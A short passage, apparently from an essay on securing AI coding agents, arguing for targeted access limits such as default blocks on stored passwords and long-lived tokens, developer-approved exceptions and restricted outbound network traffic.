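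This is a strong objection to restricting everything equally, but a weaker one to restricting only the few things that cause most of the harm. A coding agent usually needs wide access to its project folder, but rarely needs the developer's browser passwords or a token that works for months. A company can block access to these by default and let the developer approve exceptions for particular tasks. It can also limit outgoing traffic to known destinations, as Microsoft recommends for machines that run agents. An agent that does open-ended web research would need a looser rule, and therefore less sensitive data on its machine.
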